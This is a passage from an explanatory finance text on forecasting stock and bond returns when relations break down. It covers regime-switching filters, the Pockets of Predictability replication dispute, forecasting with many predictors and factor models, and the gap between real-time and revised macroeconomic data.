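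An intercept correction that adds the average of the last m errors to a forecast increases its variance by 1/m of the shock variance, but takes m periods after a break to remove the whole bias. If the forecast is a fixed average return, adding the average of the last 60 errors gives exactly the average of the last 60 returns, so the correction is the same as a 60-period rolling window.

Differencing means forecasting the change in a series instead of its level, so the old mean drops out of the equation. The simplest version is the no-change forecast. In the same example, it raises forecast error by only about 11% when there has been no break, much less than an intercept correction does, because successive values of such a persistent series are close together.

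Monthly returns have almost no such persistence, so differencing them is like using an estimation window of one month. Differencing doubles the average squared error, as does a correction based on a single error. Either method would improve the forecast only if the mean return had shifted by more than 4.5 percentage points a month.

### Results for economic series

Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, asked whether forecasters should watch for breaks or use methods that work reasonably well with or without them. Their monitoring method adds up a model's forecast errors as they arrive and signals a break when the total drifts too far from zero. The forecaster then waits a few periods for new data and gradually switches to a model fitted only to data from after the signal.

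They compared this with several other methods on 94 British and 97 American quarterly series, nearly all macroeconomic. Each forecast came from an autoregressive model with one lag. The table gives each method's typical error relative to that of the same model fitted to all the data, averaged over the series.

| Method | UK 1992–99 | UK 2000–08 | US 1975–86 | US 1986–97 | US 1998–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
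| Monitoring, 40-quarter switch | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Latest 40 quarters | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average across windows | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Weights falling by 5% a quarter | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Average of 10%, 20% and 30% a quarter | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.31 |

Averaging forecasts across estimation windows reduced forecast errors for the British series by 8% to 10%. Compared with using all the data, it was significantly better for 22 series in the later British period and significantly worse for one. The American results were weaker, and from 1975 to 1986 averaging was significantly worse for 12 series and better for none. This difference between the countries fits the theory, since Eklund and colleagues found breaks in 33 of the British series but only 6 of the American ones. But they used revised data, so the forecasts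 contain some information that wasn't available at the time.

Monitoring brought only small gains because it detects small breaks late or not at all, but it was less risky than averaging. In the worst case among the British series from 1992 to 1999, monitoring's typical error was 5% larger than the error from using all the data, while averaging's was 27% larger. A forecaster who mainly wants to avoid a very bad result might reasonably prefer monitoring.

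More elaborate models allow for further breaks, including during the forecast period. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011), in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, tested eight such models, along with simpler ones, on 60 American macroeconomic series from 1959 to 2011. The models differ in what they assume about the next regime. In one type, the new coefficients are likely to be near the average of all past regimes, and in another, near those of the latest regime.

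Bauwens and colleagues found breaks in most of the series, but no model was consistently best. For some series, a simple rolling window beat all the elaborate models. The ranking also depended on how they scored the forecasts. Models that allow for breaks mostly had smaller squared errors, but models without breaks often did better on a score that measures how much probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome.

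Pesaran and colleagues tested their weights on GDP in nine industrial economies between 1994 and 2009, using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates as the predictor. Methods that relied on estimated break dates did poorly. The weights that treated every date as equally likely to be the break made the largest improvement over weighting all observations equally, and it was statistically significant.

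### Results for stock returns

There is less evidence for asset prices, and the gains are smaller. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on futures contracts (agreements to buy or sell at a set price on a later date) for 20 national stock indices, up to November 2008. Each forecast was an average of past returns, so the methods differed only in which weeks they used and how much weight they gave each one.

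An average of the last 15 weeks had about half the bias of an average of all past weeks, but its typical error was 1.7% larger. Searching for breaks with Bai and Perron's procedure and dropping all data before the last one made the typical error 3.2% larger. Averaging across windows of up to three years made the typical error 0.2% smaller, but the improvement was not significant in any of the 20 markets. Squared error fell by about 0.4%, which would be worth having if it were real, but weekly returns are too noisy to tell.

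Yin used the weights of Pesaran and colleagues to forecast the equity premium. Stock market variance did well in that test and seemed to be most useful during financial crises.

A simulation by Pesaran and Pick helps explain why searching for breaks did so badly. They used 100 observations and shifted the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, about the same relative size as the 0.5-point fall in the earlier example. Dropping the data before an estimated break then gave a larger average squared error than averaging across windows, and the difference was about 15% of the shock variance. The procedure could place the last break so late that only about five observations remained, so a false alarm could make the error much larger. Dropping the old data gave the smaller error only when the shift was a full standard deviation, which would be 4.5 percentage points a month for the stock returns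 in the example.

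## Can a change of regime be recognised in time to use it?

After a break, forecasters have little data on the new conditions. This is less serious if the market has been in similar conditions before. For example, returns from the crash of 1987 can help to describe those of late 2008, despite two decades of mostly calmer trading in between. If a market moves back and forth between a few regimes, a forecaster can estimate what each is like from past episodes and then only has to identify the current one. That also takes time, and the regime may end before the evidence is clear.

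### Hamilton's switching model

The economist James Hamilton proposed the standard method in 1989, to describe recessions. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, explains a simple version in which only the mean differs between regimes. For the stock market it makes sense to let the volatility differ as well:

rₜ = m(sₜ) + σ(sₜ)zₜ.

Here sₜ is the regime in month t, either calm or turbulent. The mean and standard deviation of returns in that regime are m and σ, and z is a normally distributed shock with variance 1. Nobody observes the regime directly. It follows a Markov chain, so the chance of each regime next month depends only on the regime this month.

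Suppose a turbulent month has an 85% chance of being followed by another, and a calm month has a 3% chance of being followed by a turbulent one. Turbulence then lasts 6.7 months on average (1/0.15), and calm lasts 33 months (1/0.03).

Hamilton's procedure, called a filter, keeps a running probability that the market is turbulent. Let p be that probability at the end of last month. Before this month's return is known, the chance of turbulence this month is

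q = 0.85p + 0.03(1 − p).

Once the return r is known, the forecaster calculates how likely it was under each regime, using the formula for the bell curve:

f = exp[−(r − m)² / (2σ²)] / (σ√(2π)).

This gives one value for turbulence, f₁, and another for calm, f₀. Bayes' rule combines them with q into a new probability,

p = qf₁ / [qf₁ + (1 − q)f₀],

which goes back into the first equation the next month.

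The means, standard deviations and transition probabilities also have to be estimated. Forecasters usually choose the values that make the observed returns most probable. The denominator of the last equation measures how probable each month's return is under a given set of values, so running the filter through the data also provides the quantities needed for the estimation.

### One month of −9%

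Suppose a market returns an average of 1% in calm months, with a standard deviation of 3.5%, and −1% in turbulent months, with a standard deviation of 8%. After a quiet spell, there is a 10% chance that this month will be turbulent. The market then falls by 9%.

That is nearly three standard deviations below the calm mean but only one below the turbulent mean. The formula gives 0.0019 for calm and 0.0302 for turbulence, so the new probability of turbulence is

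(0.10 × 0.0302) / (0.10 × 0.0302 + 0.90 × 0.0019) = 64%.

The chance of turbulence next month is 0.64 × 0.85 + 0.36 × 0.03, or 55%. The forecast return is therefore 0.55 × (−1) + 0.45 × 1, or −0.1%, compared with +0.8% before the fall.

The investor has already lost the 9% by then. The forecast for the month after next is slightly above zero again, because the turbulence may have ended, and the forecasts for the next twelve months add up to a gain of about 4%. So even an investor who knew every parameter exactly would have a reason to stay out of the market for only one month. That reason would be weak, because the standard deviation of next month's return is now about 6.5%.

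The table shows what other returns would have done to the same 10%.

| Return this month | Chance that this month was turbulent | Chance that next month will be | Forecast return | Forecast standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +9% | 23% | 22% | +0.6% | 4.9% |
| +1% | 4% | 7% | +0.9% | 4.0% |
| −4% | 11% | 12% | +0.8% | 4.4% |
| −9% | 64% | 55% | −0.1% | 6.5% |

A gain of 9% also raises the chance of turbulence, because the regimes differ much more in volatility than in their means. A loss of 4% hardly changes it. Only about one turbulent month in six brings a loss of 9% or more, so turbulence can go on for several months before there is strong evidence of it. The average episode lasts less than seven months.

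Hamilton designed the filter to identify recessions, and it has done this well. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when American recessions begin and end. When Hamilton fitted the model to GDP growth alone, he got nearly the same average growth rates and transition probabilities as the committee's dates imply. The blog Econbrowser has published the model's recession probability every quarter since 2005 without later revising it, and Hamilton reports that this real-time record matches the NBER's dates very well.

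But each of these probabilities also uses the following quarter's GDP. If a recession starts in January, the probability for that quarter can't be calculated until second-quarter GDP is published in late July. This is faster than the committee, but share prices will have had half a year to react to the same bad news.

### Returns are harder than risk

There is little evidence that switching models forecast stock returns better than simpler methods. In *Break Risk*, Smith and Timmermann (2020) compared a new method with four established ones, using forecasts of the American market from 1936 to 2015. The new method's out-of-sample R² was 0.52 percentage points higher than that of a switching model, 0.34 points higher than that of a regression with Campbell and Thompson's sign restrictions, 0.30 points higher than that of a five-year rolling window, and 0.16 points higher than that of an average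 of forecasts from four predictors. The switching model therefore came last, behind methods as simple as the rolling window. Smith and Timmermann tested only one version of it, and they were proposing a rival method, but their test covered a long period.

The example suggests why. Fifty years of data would contain about 100 turbulent months. Even if the forecaster knew exactly which months they were, their estimated mean return would have a standard error of 0.8 points, so a true value of −1% would be hard to tell from +0.6%. Their estimated volatility, with a true value of 8%, would have a standard error of less than 0.6 points. Fifty years of data would be enough to show that turbulent months are more volatile than calm ones, but not that their average return is negative.

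Campbell and Thompson consider an investor with a risk aversion of three who can hold at most 150% of wealth in stocks. If the returns in the example are measured above the safe interest rate, the forecasts justify this investor holding 150% in stocks before the 9% fall and none after it. But if the mean return in the turbulent regime is really +0.6%, the right share after the fall is about 64%. An investor who ignores the forecast return and only wants to keep risk constant would cut their stock holding by about a third. That decision depends on the volatilities, which can be estimated much more precisely than the mean returns.

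Regime-switching models describe risk well. *Regime Changes and Financial Markets* explains that they can reproduce abrupt but persistent changes in a market's behaviour, frequent extreme returns, and correlations that vary over time. In *Strategic Asset Allocation and Consumption Decisions under Multivariate Regime Switching*, Guidolin and Timmermann (2005) needed four regimes, which they called crash, slow growth, bull and recovery, to describe American stocks and bonds together. The best mix of stocks and bonds differed considerably across these regimes.

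There is also out-of-sample evidence that regime-switching models can forecast volatility, not just describe its past. Hamilton mentions a 2004 model by Laurent Calvet and Adlai Fisher that has thousands of regimes. In their tests on exchange rates, it forecast volatility more accurately than GARCH models, with the largest gains 10 to 50 days ahead.

### A regime without a precedent

All this assumes that the current regime has occurred before. In the example, a full cycle of calm and turbulence takes about 40 months, so fifty years contain around 15 turbulent episodes. The 2022 change in the gold market had no such earlier episodes. If a forecaster had fitted a two-regime model to gold and real yields from 2006 to 2021, the filter would have assigned the months from 2022 on to whichever old regime fitted them less badly, and the forecasts would have been based on that regime.

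Hamilton notes that a switching model can also represent a permanent change, as a regime that never ends once it begins. But the forecaster can then estimate the new regime only from data since it started. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh's investor had the same problem with the dividend yield.

It is also hard to tell at the time whether a change is temporary or lasting. In April 2025, the dollar fell while yields rose, and a few weeks of data were not enough to tell which kind of change this was.

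### Finding breaks sooner with thousands of stocks

Smith and Timmermann's method is meant for breaks without a precedent. If a variable stops predicting the market as a whole, it should stop predicting many individual stocks at about the same time. They therefore looked for dates at which the relation changed across a large number of stocks at once:

rᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = aᵢₖ + bᵢₖxₜ + eᵢ,ₜ₊₁,

where i is the stock, k is the regime and x is a predictor such as the dividend-price ratio. Every stock has its own coefficients, but they all change on the same dates.

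If a break lowered every stock's mean monthly return by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the old means were known exactly, the shift would reach two standard errors after 400 months with one stock, but after only four months with 100 stocks whose surprises were independent.

Real stocks tend to rise and fall together, so each one adds less information than this. Smith and Timmermann dealt with much of the problem by removing the movements that stocks share with the market, which cut the average size of the correlation between stocks from 0.82 to 0.16.

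A study of monthly returns on 24,743 American stocks from 1926 to 2015 found eight breaks, roughly one a decade. When it tested stocks one at a time, it found no break in 82% of them. It then repeated the search using only the data an investor would have had at the time, starting with ten years and adding one month at a time. For four common predictors, this method detected every break within three to eight months of the date later estimated from the full sample. It also raised a few false alarms.

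Some of the detected breaks may have been changes in volatility rather than in how well a variable predicts returns. The model also lets each stock's volatility change at a break, and volatility is much easier to measure. Several of the break dates, such as 1929, 1934 and 2010, fall in or near periods of extreme volatility, so changes in volatility may partly explain how quickly the model detected the breaks.

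Finding a break quickly doesn't help much if the new coefficients are little more than guesses. Smith and Timmermann therefore used Bayesian estimates, which start from a prior belief and move away from it as data accumulate. They started by assuming that each predictor was probably almost useless, with only a 7.5% chance of a monthly R² above 0.5%. The resulting forecasts of the market return varied about half as much as forecasts from a ten-year rolling window, some of which reached plus or minus 7% a month.

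The forecasts beat the four established methods, and they beat the historical average by more than half a percentage point of R². An investor with a risk aversion of three would have valued them at about 2% of wealth a year, before trading costs. The results were similar for 13 of the 14 predictors tested. The advantage was largest in the three years after a detected break, as one would expect if it came from early detection.

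However, from December 1990 to April 2000 the forecasts did worse than the historical average. The dividend-price ratio was about half its usual level, so the model forecast an average excess return of only 0.2% a month. The historical average implied 0.7%, and the actual figure was 0.6%. The model had lowered the ratio's coefficient, but not nearly enough. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh estimate that the normal dividend yield shifted down in that decade, which is the kind of break the method should have handled.

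The forecasts were still low when the market crashed between 2000 and 2002 and again between 2007 and 2009, and this time low forecasts were correct. Much of the method's later success came from the same low forecasts that had been costly in the 1990s. To benefit, an investor would have had to keep using the method through almost ten bad years.

Allowing for breaks also helped less when the forecaster used more predictors. When Smith and Timmermann put four predictors into one model, they found twelve breaks, so each regime was short and the coefficients were poorly estimated. Forecasting with each of the 14 predictors separately and averaging the results worked better, giving an out-of-sample R² of 0.82%. But averaging 14 ordinary regressions for the market gave an R² only 0.08 percentage points lower.

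### Allowing for breaks that haven't happened yet

If there have been eight breaks in 90 years, more are likely. At a rate of about one a decade, the chance of a break next month is less than 1%, too small to make much difference to next month's forecast. The chance of at least one in the next twenty years is about 87%.

Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2011), in *Predictability of stock returns and asset allocation under structural breaks*, built a model that allows for breaks in the future as well as in the past. They found several past breaks in regressions of stock returns on the dividend yield or a short-term interest rate, and concluded that this instability is a very important source of risk for long-term shareholders.

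A shift in the mean return adds proportionally more uncertainty over longer horizons. Suppose annual returns have a standard deviation of 16%, and a break soon after purchase may shift the mean by an amount with a standard deviation of 3 points a year. Ordinary surprises partly cancel out over time, so their variance over H years is 256H. A shift in the mean affects every year in the same direction, so it adds 9H². This raises the variance of the total return by 3.5% over one year and by 70% over twenty years.

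Pettenuzzo and Timmermann found that, with breaks, the best proportion of wealth to hold in stocks can fall as the horizon lengthens, whereas advisers often suggest that people with long horizons should hold more. To use regimes this way, an investor needs a reasonable idea of how often changes come and how large they tend to be, but doesn't need to recognise a change in time. Even the frequency and size of changes are uncertain, because there are so few past breaks to learn from.

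### The dispute over pockets of predictability

Another approach is to check whether a forecasting model has been working lately, instead of trying to identify the market's regime. In *Pockets of Predictability*, Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2023) claimed that American stock returns are unpredictable most of the time, but that common variables do predict them during short periods, or "pockets". They argued that these pockets arise because investors are slow to revise their beliefs about companies' future cash flows. Rossi similarly found that some predictors worked only in certain decades, but Farmer and colleagues also argued that investors could have spotted the pockets while they lasted.

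They used daily data from 1926 to 2016 and four predictors: the dividend-price ratio, the Treasury bill rate, the term spread and the recent variance of stock returns. Each day, they fitted a regression to roughly the last two and a half years, with the most weight on the latest days. They then calculated the differences between its squared errors and those of the historical average, and fitted a second weighted regression to these differences. If the second regression predicted that the first would remain more accurate than the historical average, they classified the day as part of a pocket and used the first regression's forecast. Otherwise they used the historical average.

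Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024) replicated the study in a paper with the same main title, *Pockets of Predictability*. They found that the original study's code for the second regression, which should have used only past differences, also gave weight to days after the date in question. The test of whether the model was about to do well therefore relied on errors the model hadn't yet made.

This can make a useless model look useful. Suppose a model beats the historical average, or "wins", in a random half of all months. An analyst calls a month a pocket if the model won at least two of the three months centred on it. The possible patterns are win-win-win, win-win-loss, win-loss-win and loss-win-win, all equally likely. The model wins the middle month in three of the four, so it appears to win 75% of the time inside pockets. If the analyst had used the three previous months instead, it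 would have won 50% of the time.

Cakici and colleagues reported that correcting the code invalidated most of the original conclusions. According to the University of Bremen's *International Research with Bremen Participants Debunks Stock Market Myths*, the pockets of predictability found with the corrected code were hardly stable and far too unreliable for investment decisions. The *Journal of Finance*, which had published the original article, published the replication in 2025.

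Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024) admitted the mistake in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, within two months of the replication's first draft. An early version of their project had weighted data from both before and after each date, and they had compiled an old function from that version under a name that suggested it used only past data.

They pointed out that the return forecasts had used only past data and that the error affected only the choice of pockets, so they thought pockets might still exist even if the published method could not have found them in real time. They compared this with recessions, which economists also identify only afterwards, but conceded that future returns might have biased the choice of pockets. The example above suggests that this concession matters, because choosing periods after seeing the results will produce apparent pockets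 even where none exist.

With the code corrected, the method found many more pockets, some only one day long. Farmer and colleagues blamed noise in the forecasts. To reduce it, they limited the most extreme forecasts, then multiplied each forecast by a number between zero and one-third that depended on how well recent forecasts had done. They also simplified the rule for classifying pockets and ignored any that lasted less than 21 trading days.

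The amended method placed between 27% and 32% of days in pockets, depending on the predictor. Inside them, forecasts from the Treasury bill rate and the term spread beat the historical average significantly at the 5% level, and forecasts from the variance of returns did so at the 10% level. Forecasts from the dividend-price ratio were not significantly better than the average. Outside the pockets, none of the four predictors had significant predictive power. Trading on the forecasts would have earned between 2.7% and 5.5% a year more than the strategies' exposure to the market would explain. Farmer and colleagues concluded that their main findings still held.

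The critics, Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), then examined the amended method in *The Devil in the Details*. They identified nine choices that could reasonably have been different, such as how strongly to shrink the forecasts and how long a pocket must last. Combining the alternatives gave 19,440 versions, most of which did not forecast significantly better than the historical average. For several ways of combining the predictors, the version Farmer and colleagues had chosen was among the best 1%.

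Two choices mattered most. The strategy that averages the forecasts from the four predictors earned an extra 4.51% a year in the amended version. Restoring a time trend that the 2023 method had used to classify pockets cut this to 1.65%, although Farmer and colleagues had written that omitting it was unimportant. Shrinking the forecasts towards the historical average instead of towards zero cut it to 1.05%. The limit on extreme forecasts accounted for more than a third of the extra return.

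The gains had also mostly disappeared by the end of the data. Between 1990 and 2016, the typical version earned almost no extra return, and its Sharpe ratio was below the market's 0.43. After trading costs of 0.1% per trade, the version Farmer and colleagues preferred earned no significant extra return in those years. Even at 0.05%, which Cakici and colleagues consider an upper limit for someone trading index funds or futures, the strategies' risk-adjusted returns were no better than the market's.

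The count of 19,440 somewhat overstates the evidence against the amended method. The versions share the same data and most of their steps, so they amount to far fewer separate tests, and some are plainly worse ideas than others. If noisy forecasts are the problem, versions that reduce the noise less should perform worse, and their failure doesn't count against the amended method. It is harder to see why a useful method should depend so heavily on shrinking towards zero rather than towards the historical average, since both reduce noise.

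Farmer and colleagues also chose the amendments after the corrected method had failed, and tested them on the same returns. According to Cakici and colleagues, earlier drafts of the comment shrank the forecasts towards the historical average and allowed a wider range of weights. Each change may have been justified, but the old data can no longer show whether the final version works. Returns since 2016 could provide a cleaner test, though ten years may be too few to settle the matter.

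## Does adding many macroeconomic variables repair the forecast?

The dispute over pockets of predictability concerned four variables, but governments publish hundreds of others every month, on jobs, production, housing, wages and money, and any of them might help to predict a price. Including them all reduces the risk of leaving out a useful one, which can make forecasts worse. However, the forecaster then has to estimate a coefficient for each variable, and twenty years of data contain only 240 months.

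### Too many coefficients for the data

Suppose a forecaster regresses 240 months of returns on 15 predictors that have nothing to do with returns. With k useless predictors and T months, the in-sample R² will average k/(T − 1), which here is 15/239, or 6.3%.

Out of sample, those coefficients only add noise. If the predictors are normally distributed and independent from month to month, the forecasts' average squared error will be (T − 2)/(T − k − 2) times that of the historical average. Here that ratio is 238/223, so the average squared error is 6.7% higher. The table shows how quickly both figures grow. The last two rows match the sizes of two datasets that researchers have used to forecast bond returns.

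| Useless predictors | In-sample R², 240 months | Rise in squared error, 240 months | In-sample R², 600 months | Rise in squared error, 600 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 6.3% | 6.7% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 68 | 28% | 40% | 11% | 13% |
| 131 | 55% | 122% | 22% | 28% |

Some real predictors may be useful. But even if the 15 had a combined true R² of 2%, which would be very good for monthly stock returns, the regression would still do 4.6% worse than the historical average with 20 years of data. It would need about 63 years of data to break even.

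### Averaging many small forecasts

One way around this is to run a separate regression for each variable and average the forecasts. Rapach, Strauss and Zhou recommended this for the stock market in *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction* (2010), in response to Welch and Goyal's finding that the individual regressions forecast badly. They used American data for 1947 to 2005 and, according to The Capital Spectator's *COMBINATION FORECASTS* (2010), 15 economic variables. The combined forecast beat the historical average significantly and consistently over time. The gains from this kind of averaging are small in absolute terms. When Smith and Timmermann averaged 14 ordinary regressions, the monthly R² was about 0.74%.

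Averaging works mainly by making the forecasts less extreme. If the 15 predictors are unrelated to one another, averaging their forecasts gives almost the same result as dividing every slope in the big regression by 15. This cuts the variance of the estimation noise to 1/225 of its original size but keeps about 13% of the signal's benefit. With a combined true R² of 2% and 240 months of data, the average forecast has an out-of-sample R² of about 0.2%, compared with −4.6% for the big regression. Averaging keeps more of the signal if the predictors overlap, as valuation ratios do.

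The benefit also depends on how much the forecasts disagree. For any return r, forecasts fᵢ and average forecast f̄,

(r − f̄)² = average of (r − fᵢ)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

If one model forecasts −1%, another forecasts 3% and the return is 2%, their squared errors are 9 and 1, an average of 5. The average forecast is 1%, with a squared error of 1. If the models had forecast 0.5% and 1.5% instead, their squared errors would have averaged 1.25, and averaging the forecasts would have reduced that by only 0.25.

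Rapach and Zhou (2013), in *Forecasting Stock Returns*, described newer forecasting strategies as an improvement on the regressions that had failed. Denk and Löffler (2024), however, found no evidence that combined forecasts had predicted the American equity premium in recent decades. They also found none for two alternatives, penalised regression (which keeps many variables but shrinks their coefficients) and methods that compress the variables into a few. They report that the errors of the individual forecasts had become more correlated, so averaging cancels out less of the error, which may partly explain why combined forecasts stopped working.

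That correlation can arise even when the market hasn't changed. As the sample grows, the estimated coefficient of a useless variable moves towards zero, and the forecast based on it moves towards the historical average. Fifteen such forecasts will end up nearly identical, so averaging them won't improve the forecast.

### Compressing a panel into factors

Many economic series move together, because a recession affects jobs, production and incomes at once. A factor model uses this to replace a large collection of series, called a panel, with a few summary series. The first summary series, or factor, is a weighted sum,

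fₜ = λ₁x₁ₜ + λ₂x₂ₜ + … + λₙxₙₜ,

where each x is one economic series, usually as a growth rate. The weights λ make the factor account for as much as possible of the variation in all the series together. A second factor does the same for what is left, and so on. These are the panel's principal components. The forecaster then regresses returns on one or two factors, so the regression needs one or two slopes instead of a hundred.

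Sydney Ludvigson and Serena Ng reduced 131 economic and financial series for 1964 to 2007 to eight factors, which they used to predict the excess returns on American government bonds over the next year. *Forecasting through the Rear-view Mirror* (Ghysels, Horan and Moench, 2012) describes their work and tests it further. The combination that predicted best consisted of the first factor, its cube, the eighth factor and the square of the fifth. Nearly all the predictive power came from the first factor, which mostly reflects production and employment.

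Ghysels and colleagues checked this for 1982 to 2007. Two yield spreads, which are gaps between the yields of bonds with different maturities, alone explained 18% of the variation in two-year bonds' excess returns. Adding the first factor raised this to 28%, and the other three terms raised it only to 29%. For five-year bonds, the first factor raised the figure from 19% to 23%. These figures are in-sample, but they are far larger than any for the stock market.

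A factor can leave out most of the variation in the series it summarizes. In a panel of 68 purely macroeconomic series that Ghysels and colleagues put together, the first factor explained 85% of the variation in one series but only about 1% in the median series. If a bond price depends on something that only one or two series measure, such as housing starts, the first factor may miss it. The factor's weights also reflect how the series move together, not how well they predict returns.

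### Figures that arrive late and change later

The employment figure for March 1995 that a researcher downloads today differs from the one investors saw in April 1995. Statistical agencies publish an estimate, correct it over the next few months as more survey responses arrive, and recalculate the seasonal adjustments for years afterwards. Ludvigson and Ng used the final figures, as did most earlier research on bonds.

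In the panel of 68 series, the first estimate came out an average of 13 days after the end of the month, and more than a month after for the slowest series. So at the end of March, a forecaster has February's figures for most series and only January's for some. The revisions were also large, and for the median series their variance was 41% of the variance of the final figures.

Final figures can seem to predict returns even when nothing could have. Suppose investors expect a growth rate m, but the final figure turns out to be m + e, where m and e each have a variance of 1. Bond prices gradually fall as investors learn that the economy was stronger than they thought, so the return over the next year is

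r = −2e + u,

where u has a variance of 16. Nobody can predict e or u, so nobody can predict the return. Yet a regression of r on the final figure finds a slope of −1 and an R² of 10%, because the final figure contains e. A regression on m, which investors did know, correctly finds nothing.

Ghysels and colleagues measured how much this matters by repeating the bond forecasts with the figures available at each date. Starting with data for 1982 to 1994, they forecast the next year's excess return each month from 1995 to 2006, re-estimating everything each time. The table shows how much each addition reduced the average squared error of a forecast based on the two yield spreads.

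| Added to the yield spreads | Two-year bond | Five-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| First factor, final figures | 13% | 11% |
| First factor, figures available at the time | 2% | 2% |
| Only the revisions made more than a year later | 9% | 8% |

With the figures available at the time, the gain was still statistically significant, but only about a sixth as large. Without the yield spreads, the real-time factor did 1% worse than the average past return. The published version, *Forecasting through the Rearview Mirror* (Ghysels, Horan and Moench, 2018), also concludes that real-time data substantially reduce the predictive power of macroeconomic variables.

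The last row is strong evidence that some of the original predictability was false. Statisticians made those revisions after the one-year return was complete, so no investor could have used them and they could not have moved the price during that year. One possible reason for the false predictability is that agencies estimate seasonal patterns partly from later data, and a recession can distort those estimates. The revised figure for one month would then partly reflect what happened to the economy afterwards.

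One possible defense of the original result is that investors know more than the official first estimates show, because they talk to companies, watch markets and may guess which way a revision will go. If so, first estimates understate what was predictable. Ghysels and colleagues tested this by using past revisions, financial data and surveys of professional forecasters to predict the final figures. The predictable part helped somewhat for two-year bonds but not significantly for five-year bonds, while the unpredictable part remained significant for both.

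A single well-known series shows a similar loss. Adding the monthly count of jobs outside farming, which bond traders watch closely, raised the in-sample R² for two-year bonds from 17% to 37% with the final count, but only to 29% with the first published count. Later corrections therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the apparent gain from the final count.

### The inputs fail at the same time

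To forecast prices more than a month or so ahead, a forecaster also needs forecasts of the economic variables, and these tend to go wrong when price forecasts do. Someone forecasting bond prices in early 2021, for example, needed a view on inflation. Professional forecasters in the Blue Chip survey expected 2.0% for the year in January, and the US Congressional Budget Office expected 1.9% in February. In March, Federal Reserve policymakers expected 2.4% on a slightly different measure. The actual monthly rates, annualized, averaged 6.9%.

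Stevanović (2026) asked in *Who Saw It Coming?* whether better methods or more data would have helped. Each forecast in the table covers all of 2021 and uses only data through December 2020. The simple model forecasts inflation from its last value and the model's last forecast error.

| Forecast | Average inflation in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Actual | 6.9% |
| Simple model, fitted to 1960–2020 | 3.5% |
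| Switching model with two regimes | 3.3% |
| Average of five machine-learning methods, 128 economic series | 3.0% |
| Simple model, fitted to 1973–1980 | 6.2% |
| Simple model plus its average errors in 1973–1980 | 5.0% |
| Simple model plus its errors in 1978–79 | 6.8% |

Adding 128 series made the forecast slightly worse. Several past values of each series, plus some factors, gave about 550 predictors for about 730 months of data. The methods could handle that many predictors because they shrink or select coefficients, but nearly all those months came from years when inflation behaved differently. Extra variables don't help much when so few months are relevant. Stevanović concludes that the forecast failed because of the mix of years in the sample, not the form of the model.

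The forecasts that used the 1970s did much better, but they relied partly on hindsight. The 6.8% is close to the actual average only because large monthly errors offset one another. For October, for example, that method forecast 4.7% and the actual rate was 11.5%. The more cautious version, which averages errors over eight years, missed by almost two points. Stevanović reports making such a forecast in May 2021, and argues that supply shortages and rising oil prices were already reasons to use the 1970s in December 2020. A similar test on 1979 also came within half a point. But inflation surged in both years, so these tests don't measure how often the method would predict a surge that doesn't happen.

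Some ordinary people saw the rise coming sooner. In a New York Federal Reserve survey for February 2021, the median American over 60 expected inflation of 4.0% over the next year, while the median for those under 40 was 3.0%. By the middle of the year, the older group expected nearly 6%. Stevanović attributes the older group's higher expectations to their memories of the 1970s. The gap between the two groups was typically about half a point before the pandemic but widened to almost two points in 2021, so older people's usual tendency to expect more inflation can't fully explain it. The comparison doesn't control for other differences between the age groups.

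An error in an input causes an error in the price forecast. Suppose each extra point of inflation raises the two-year interest rate by half a point. A forecaster who used the simple model's inflation figure of 3.5% instead of 6.9% would forecast an interest rate 1.7 points too low and a two-year bond price about 3.4% too high.

Forecasts had the same weakness during the financial crisis. Rossi shows that forecasts made three quarters ahead by the Federal Reserve's staff and by professional forecasters greatly underestimated the fall in output in 2008–09. She also cites Ng and Wright, who found that some variables would have helped predict the downturn, but these were not the variables that were useful in normal times. A forecaster who uses many variables may therefore include the right one but give it almost no weight.

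### Macroeconomic variables against price trends

Past prices have no publication delay and are not revised. Traders have long used technical indicators to look for trends in them. *Forecasting the Equity Risk Premium* (Neely, Rapach and colleagues, 2013) compared 14 of these indicators with 14 macroeconomic variables, using American data from December 1950 to December 2011.

Each technical indicator gives either a buy signal (1) or a sell signal (0). Six compare the stock index's average over the last one to three months with its average over the last nine or twelve, and give a buy signal when the shorter average is at least as high. Two give a buy signal when the index is at least as high as it was nine or twelve months ago. The other six apply the same comparison of averages to a running total of trading volume, which adds a month's volume if prices rose or held steady and subtracts it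 if they fell.

Neely and colleagues regressed the next month's equity premium on each technical indicator and each macroeconomic variable separately. They also compressed each group into a few principal components. The technical indicators forecast as well as the macroeconomic variables or better. The in-sample R² of a model with both groups equalled the sum of the R²s from the separate models, so the two groups seem to contain different information. The technical indicators were better at detecting the fall in the equity premium around the start of a recession, while the macroeconomic variables were better at detecting its rise near the end. Out of sample, the model with both groups performed best and significantly beat the historical average.

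Most of these "macroeconomic" variables are market data, such as interest rates, valuation ratios and stock volatility. Neely and colleagues allowed for a publication delay only for inflation. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether jobs or production figures would help a stock market forecaster in real time.

In the retest by Welch and colleagues, with data to 2020, the technical predictor from this research has a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.20%, compared with 0.14% for the Treasury bill rate, 0.11% for inflation, 0.02% for the term spread and −0.12% for the dividend-price ratio. By Campbell and Thompson's formula, an R² of 0.20% would raise an investor's expected excess return by about 17% before trading costs. But even with the full sample, the predictor's t-statistic is only 1.61, so the relation could easily be due to chance.

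### Where extra variables have helped

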